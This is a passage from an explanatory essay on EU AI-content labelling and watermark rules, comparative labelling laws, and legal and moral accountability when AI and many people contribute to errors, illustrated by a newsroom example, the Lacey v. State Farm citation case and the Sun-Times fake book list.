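| Article body, as Ben approved it | whatever remains of earlier marks | not required if his review was substantive |
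| Model C's summary | no watermark required under the Code | required |
| Omar's photograph without the tree | required if the removal changed the meaning | required if the result is a deepfake |
| Mei's flood-alert code | not required | not required |

The summary needs no watermark because the Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is too short to mark reliably. If Model C had delivered the summary in a file that can hold metadata, such as a Word document, the file would still need a signed record. But once the text is on a web page, a detector could find Model A's watermark in the body and nothing in the summary. A reader who relied on the detector would then distrust the body, which Ben read, rather than the summary, which nobody read.

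### From two classes to three icons

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, required deployers to sort deepfakes and public-interest texts into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an account of the changes by the law firm Freshfields. The final version of 10 June 2026 dropped this classification. A signatory's label must show the letters "AI", or a national equivalent where language laws require one. Stating whether AI generated or modified the content is optional.

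The distinction survives in the icons that the EU offers with the Code. There are three, and deployers may use an equivalent label of their own. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* explains when each one applies:

| Icon | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI + GENERATED | AI made everything, with no human-created elements or editorial control apart from prompting | AI-generated news summaries |
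| AI + MODIFIED | AI partly changed existing human-made content | a politician's face swapped into a real photograph |
| AI | AI was involved, or the deployer adds its own explanation | a video with the words "voices generated with" before the icon |

Model C's summary fits the first icon. If Ben's review was too superficial and the article's body also needed a label, only the basic icon would be accurate for the body. AI didn't make everything, because Ana wrote 250 of the words, and it didn't modify an existing human text, because Model A wrote the first draft and Ana edited it. Neither of the two more specific icons covers a person editing an AI draft, which is one of the most common ways of working.

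The designers tested the icons on people in several EU countries. They examined whether participants noticed, understood and trusted each icon, and how authentic they thought the content was. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, participants noticed all the designs, but those with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. The Code gives no sample sizes or scores, and the study is due to be published separately.

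The Code states that labels are meant to inform people about content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The labelling experiments described earlier suggest that many readers will judge trustworthiness from the labels anyway.

### What has applied since when?

Most of Article 50 took effect at once, but providers of older systems got extra time for machine-readable marks:

| Date | What began |
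|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | labels by deployers, and marks by providers of newly launched systems |
| 2 December 2026 | marks by providers of systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | for signatories of the Code, watermark detection that works across different companies' systems |

The extension for older systems has ended, as Jarovsky (2026) reported on 2 December in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Deployers never had an extension. Text that AI generated before August also needs a label if the newspaper publishes it later without review.

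Breaking the rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. The European Commission and a board of national representatives have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign it have to show that their own methods are good enough, and authorities assess those methods individually.

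### How do other countries treat partial AI use?

China, South Korea, India and California have also adopted labelling laws. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, South Korea's AI Basic Act in January 2026, and India's amended rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. California's AI Transparency Act was set to take effect in August 2026. The table gives the rules as they stood in early 2026, so later amendments may have changed some details.

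| Place | What triggers the duty | Partial AI use | Duty to preserve marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes that AI generated or synthesised | no separate class | nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label |
| South Korea | output from generative AI, with a clearer notice for realistic fakes | no threshold in the Act | none in the Act |
| India | realistic audio, pictures or video that a computer created or altered | routine, good-faith editing is exempt | platforms may not let users remove labels or metadata |
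| California | pictures, video or audio from AI systems with more than a million monthly users | covers altered as well as new content | large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data, from 2027 |

India's and California's rules don't cover text, so they wouldn't apply to the flood article. They would apply to Omar's photograph if the tool that removed the tree met their conditions. China's and South Korea's laws cover text, but neither has an exemption like the EU's for articles that an editor has reviewed.

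The EU is more detailed than the others about where editing ends, but weaker on keeping marks in place. China prohibits anyone from maliciously removing a label, while the EU's corresponding commitments are in a voluntary code that binds only the companies that sign it. This difference may matter more than the exact definition of editing when a work passes through several hands, because the mark can be lost at each step.

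### Do the EU's rules inform anyone?

Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, criticises the marking duty as "Machine-Only Transparency". Someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, because only a detector can read it. The Act requires that people get clear information no later than their first exposure to the content. But for hidden marks, the Commission takes "first exposure" to mean when someone decides to check the content and opens a detector. On that reading, a provider can comply without informing anyone who doesn't think to check.

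The Code partly addresses this criticism. Signatories must offer free detection, except to heavy users of smaller services, and must open it to the public if the public may see the content. The detection rule for February 2027 should also save people from trying each company's detector in turn. For ordinary text, however, signatories may limit watermark checks to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because unreliable results could mislead people. This restriction is supposed to be temporary, but until it ends, Ball's criticism is justified for most readers of text.

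Other critics think watermarks make AI writing worse because they influence which words a model chooses. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv report in which Kalina Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the 200-token threshold exists for this reason. Dino Pedreschi agreed. Both helped to lead the drafting of the Code, so an independent comparison of marked and unmarked text would be more persuasive.

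Publishers have a commercial reason to avoid the visible label. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk also cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media they know is AI-generated. The exception for reviewed text lets a newspaper avoid that loss. This could usefully encourage the newspaper to pay someone to read the summary, but it could also tempt the newspaper to describe a glance as a review.

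An authority would find it hard to tell the difference. Established media companies may use their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must name who holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures for review, but Bontcheva and colleagues don't require a record of each review. They also say the review commitment must not affect editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources, and a detailed log of who checked what could endanger both. The newspaper could therefore comply with the Code without keeping any evidence that Ben read the flood article, even though its exemption depends on whether he did.

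## Who is held to account when many hands were involved?

Even if nobody can prove how carefully Ben read the flood article, someone has to answer the resident who complains about it. Everyone at the newspaper has a partial excuse. Ana didn't know that Model B had changed the figure. To catch the change, Ben would have had to notice that two words were missing. Whoever set up the automatic summaries had nothing to do with this one.

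When many people each contribute a little to a decision, nobody seems answerable for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about government officials. He preferred to look at what each person did and whether their excuse holds up. "Someone else would have done it anyway" is a poor excuse, and ignorance is a good one only if the person had no duty to find out. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that can punish someone who couldn't have known about the problem. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats careful and careless people alike.

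By that standard, Ben should answer for the body of the article. He could have rejected it, and checking its figures was part of his job. The summary came later, so whoever decided to publish summaries unread should answer for it, not Ben.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts her four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Ben might blame the computer ("Model B did it") or treat the error as inevitable ("these tools always make the odd mistake"). The second excuse counts against him, because an editor who knows that a tool makes mistakes has more reason to check its work.

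### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. If it causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. Neither Ben nor Model B's developers could have predicted that the model would delete those two words from that sentence.

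A common reply is that people who choose to deploy a system remain answerable for it, because they can foresee the kind of error it might make even if they can't foresee the particular one. On this view, Ben is answerable because he controlled whether the newspaper published the sentence, even though he didn't control how Model B edited it.

This reply works well for errors that a reasonable check would catch. Suppose instead that the speech model had transcribed "fourteen" as "forty" and someone had then lost the recording. Ben could not have found the mistake however carefully he read the article. It would be unfair to blame him, but the newspaper would still owe readers a correction. So someone may be accountable for an error even when no one is to blame for it.

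The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome, in which people blame someone who had little real control. She called that person's position a *moral crumple zone*, because the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. AIhub adds that this person often also does the routine correcting that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit.

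Whether Ben is in a crumple zone depends on his working conditions. If he had Ana's notes, a marked-up copy of Model B's changes and half an hour, he was an editor who missed something. If the newspaper gave him 60 articles a day and showed him only the final text, his approval mostly put a name on the result. Blaming him for the summary because his was the last human name in the log would be a clear example of a crumple zone.

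### Who gets the blame, and who gets the credit?

Experiments suggest that Elish's worry is realistic. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank, such as discriminating against some applicants. The descriptions didn't indicate which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The effect persisted when participants imagined being that human.

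Participants thought the AI had less autonomy, which seems to explain much of the effect. The studies were not preregistered, and they all involved bank loans, so the size of the effect may differ in a newsroom.

People may blame the human more even when they think the AI mattered just as much to the outcome. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes one experiment in which 82 people rated a human and an AI in a scenario that gave the human little agency. Their counterfactual judgements (how things would have gone otherwise) did not differ between the two, but the average blame score was 86.5 for the human and 57.2 for the AI. In a version that gave the human more agency, the scores were 93.8 and 25.3. Other studies have found that people blame machines more than humans, so the result depends partly on the scenario.

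A court can't order an AI system to pay, so any blame jurors would place on it has to go elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied where it goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set that included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

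In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company that deployed the AI. The range is wide because there are several reasonable ways to calculate the movement. The participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case and hear lawyers argue it. Still, a victim whose share of the fault rises may receive less compensation, even though the victim's conduct hasn't changed.

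*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes an influential argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who write with AI open themselves to blame if something goes wrong, but don't earn matching praise if it goes well. On this view, Ana would deserve little praise for an elegant paragraph that Model A wrote, but criticism if she let a false one through.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* partly supports this. It reports a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced a helpful or harmful text with a standard language model, with a model trained on that person's earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave more credit for a helpful text if the model was personalised, but personalisation made no significant difference to blame for a harmful text, with a partial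 exception in China. British participants blamed people more when they had used either kind of model than when they had used none.

Another study, *What Makes Creation Human?* (Formosa et al., 2026), suggests that people don't always keep the blame. It found that as a creator receives more help, people see that creator as less of an author and less responsible. This didn't depend entirely on whether the help came from AI or another person. The two findings may be compatible, because responsibility for a creative work isn't the same as blame for a harmful one.

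### How false citations reached a court

The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that hundreds of court decisions have touched on false citations and similar AI fabrications. One of them, *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), is an unusually well-documented case of many hands, because a judge made the participants explain under oath what each had done. The research passed between two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, which jointly represented a woman suing her insurer.

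The order and sworn statements published by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) show how the checks failed:

| Who | What they did | Why they didn't check the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George | used three AI tools for an outline and emailed it without mentioning them | assumed the people drafting the brief would check |
| An associate at K&L Gates | drafted the brief and checked only the cases found in separate research | believed someone had already checked the outline |
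| A partner at K&L Gates | commented on the draft | presumed that the final steps before filing included a check |
| Ellis George | finalised and filed the brief | Copeland assumed a check had taken place |

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases it cited did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, looked up some of the cases because he found them persuasive. He emailed the lawyers about two he couldn't verify. They replaced those two citations and resubmitted the brief about two hours later, with around half a dozen AI errors still in it. Wilner thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst part, because the lawyers now knew there was a problem and still didn't mention AI.

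K&L Gates argued that it should not be punished because its lawyers had not used AI on the brief or known that Copeland had, and because the firm had neither signed nor filed the brief. Wilner nevertheless ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them and made each liable for the whole sum. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer.

The mistake also harmed the client. Wilner struck out the briefs and refused to order the insurer to hand over the disputed documents, so she lost the motion. He acknowledged that she was clearly not at fault and made sure that she owed none of the money.

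A simple label on Copeland's outline would probably have helped. The lawyers who read it had access to a legal database, and the associate had checked every case that didn't come from the outline. "Some of this research comes from AI" might have been enough to make someone check the outline's cases too. Labeling the finished brief would have been too late to help the firms, and Wilner found the errors without a label.

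A provenance record linking each citation to its source could have helped after Wilner's email. The lawyers could have used it to find and check every case taken from the outline. It might also have shown whether an AI tool had produced the errors or Copeland had copied something incorrectly, which he couldn't say himself. It probably wouldn't have changed who paid, because Wilner already knew who had done what and still held both firms liable.

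### How imaginary books reached two newspapers

The same month, a freelance writer's AI-generated text passed through a much looser chain. In February 2025, Marco Buscaglia had put together a summer supplement called "Heat Index" for King Features, which sells comics, columns and other material to newspapers. He used AI and didn't check its output. Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, reports that ten of the supplement's 15 recommended books had false titles and descriptions. The listed authors were real, which made the list look plausible.

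*A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) is The Philadelphia Inquirer's own account of the episode. The newspaper printed the supplement on 15 May with the Inquirer's name on the cover, although its newsroom had no part in editing it. The Chicago Sun-Times printed it on 18 May, and a book blogger pointed out the fake titles the next day.

King Features could have checked the list before selling it, and either newspaper could have checked it before printing. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the Sun-Times's owner said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement, because they assumed King Features had. The newspaper's circulation department had bought it to save money, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. Connecticut Public (2025) notes that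 a fifth of the newspaper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier. Those cuts probably don't explain the lack of review, because the owner had not reviewed King Features supplements in the past either.

Buscaglia accepted full blame and lost his work with King Features. The Sun-Times didn't charge subscribers for the edition, according to its statement in *Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025). It also promised to hold bought-in material to its own editorial standards and to tell readers where that material came from.

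Melissa Bell, chief executive of the newspaper's owner, counted her own quick approval of the deal among five human mistakes. In her apology, which Belshaw quotes, she wrote, "AI didn't submit the stories, or send them out to partners. People did." This is close to the standard reply to the responsibility gap.

If Buscaglia had labeled the text as AI-written, King Features would have stopped the supplement, because it banned AI-written content. But the ban also gave him a reason not to label it. A record made by his writing software might have revealed that he used AI, though he could have prevented that by pasting the text into a new document.

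A record of who at King Features had checked the supplement would have helped the newspapers more. If it had been blank, they would have known not to assume that someone had checked. They could also have searched for the 15 titles in a few minutes, without knowing how the list was written.

### Making someone pay without measuring shares

Wilner didn't calculate how much of the error each firm had caused. The law often avoids that calculation by assigning duties to people in particular positions, which also avoids disputes over degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares.

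The person who signs holds one such position. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who presents a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The Linux kernel's sign-off works similarly. The duty can be strict. *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) describes *Kruse v. Karlen*, in which a man representing himself hired a consultant to draft his brief. The brief contained fake citations, and the court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000.

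Publishers and employers have similar duties. A newspaper that prints someone else's defamatory statement can generally be liable as if it had made the statement itself. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. If the flood article led to a successful claim, the resident would therefore normally collect from the newspaper, which could deal with Ben separately. The EU's exception for reviewed text likewise requires a person or organisation to hold editorial responsibility.

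When several parties are liable, *joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of them. Under *proportionate liability*, each pays only for its own share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim is 1% at fault, a wealthy defendant 1%, and a poorer defendant 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the wealthy defendant. Under proportionate liability, that defendant owes $1,000, and the victim may never recover the rest.

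Joint and several liability suits long chains because the victim doesn't have to work out each defendant's share or worry about whether each one can pay. It can be harsh on a defendant who did little wrong, although that defendant can often seek a contribution from the others. The defendants argue over their shares after the victim has been paid.

Some laws require responsibility to be divided into shares. Nguyen and colleagues point to a 2026 Colorado law on discrimination by automated decision systems, which divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Many American states also reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help victims when jurors shift the AI's blame to a user who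 can't pay, but it wouldn't fully protect them when jurors shift the blame to the victims themselves.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by software. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who suffers an injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they can't reduce what they owe the victim by arguing that someone else contributed to the damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

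The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it wouldn't cover the flood article. It could cover Mei's flood-alert program if the newspaper offered the program to readers as an app. Suppose a faulty line of code stopped the alert, and a resident lost a car that she would otherwise have moved. The resident could claim against the newspaper as the app's manufacturer without finding out whether Mei or the AI agent wrote the line.

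Provenance records could still matter in such a case. If the resident has a plausible claim, a court can order the newspaper to disclose relevant evidence. If the newspaper refuses, the court must presume that the app was defective unless the newspaper proves otherwise. But the newspaper has to disclose only evidence it already has, so the rule gives it more reason to hand over logs than to create them.

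American courts may also demand records of AI use. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that a judge in Connecticut ordered one side to hand over the prompts its expert witness used to prepare a report. The judge treated the prompts as part of the expert's method, like a formula or code. The order was on hold pending an objection. If other judges agree, a detailed log could help or hurt an expert, depending on how carefully they worked.

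### Why copyright has to separate the human parts

In a work made by both people and AI, American copyright law protects only what a person created. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said it decides case by case whether a person determined enough of the work's expression, meaning its particular words, images or sounds. The Office says that prompts alone don't give a person enough control with current tools. Copyright can protect a person's own text or drawing if it is still perceptible in the AI's output. It can also protect a person's creative changes to that output, or a creative selection and arrangement of AI-made pieces.

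Applicants have to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. Applied to the flood article, the test gives different answers for different passages:

| Words | History | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Ana wrote them and nobody changed them | protected |
| 100 | Ana wrote them and Model B reworded them | protected as far as her expression is still perceptible |
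| 350 | Model A wrote them, and Model B reworded 50 | not protected in themselves |
| 50 (the summary) | Model C wrote them | not protected |

Copyright might also protect Ana's selection and arrangement of the passages if they were creative enough. That would stop someone from copying the article's arrangement, but not from reusing Model A's sentences.

The Office had already divided a work this way in 2023. It registered the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but excluded the individual images, which the author had made with the image generator Midjourney. In January 2025 it registered a picture assembled from AI-generated pieces, again covering only the person's selection and arrangement of the pieces.

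In the main court decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work must have a human author in the first instance. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture, so the decision leaves open how much a person has to contribute when using AI. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to make a picture in Midjourney and then edited it. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he wouldn't exclude the AI-generated parts, and he sued in 2024. He argues that his prompts amounted to creative control. The Office compares prompting to instructing a hired artist, which doesn't make someone the author of the picture.

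These divisions are possible in copyright because it concerns origin, particularly the origin of expression, and no one has to decide who caused an error. But the Copyright Office generally relies on what applicants disclose. An applicant who knowingly gives false information risks invalidating the registration.

The test also overlooks Ana's reporting, because copyright doesn't protect facts. Another newspaper could report everything she learned in its own words.
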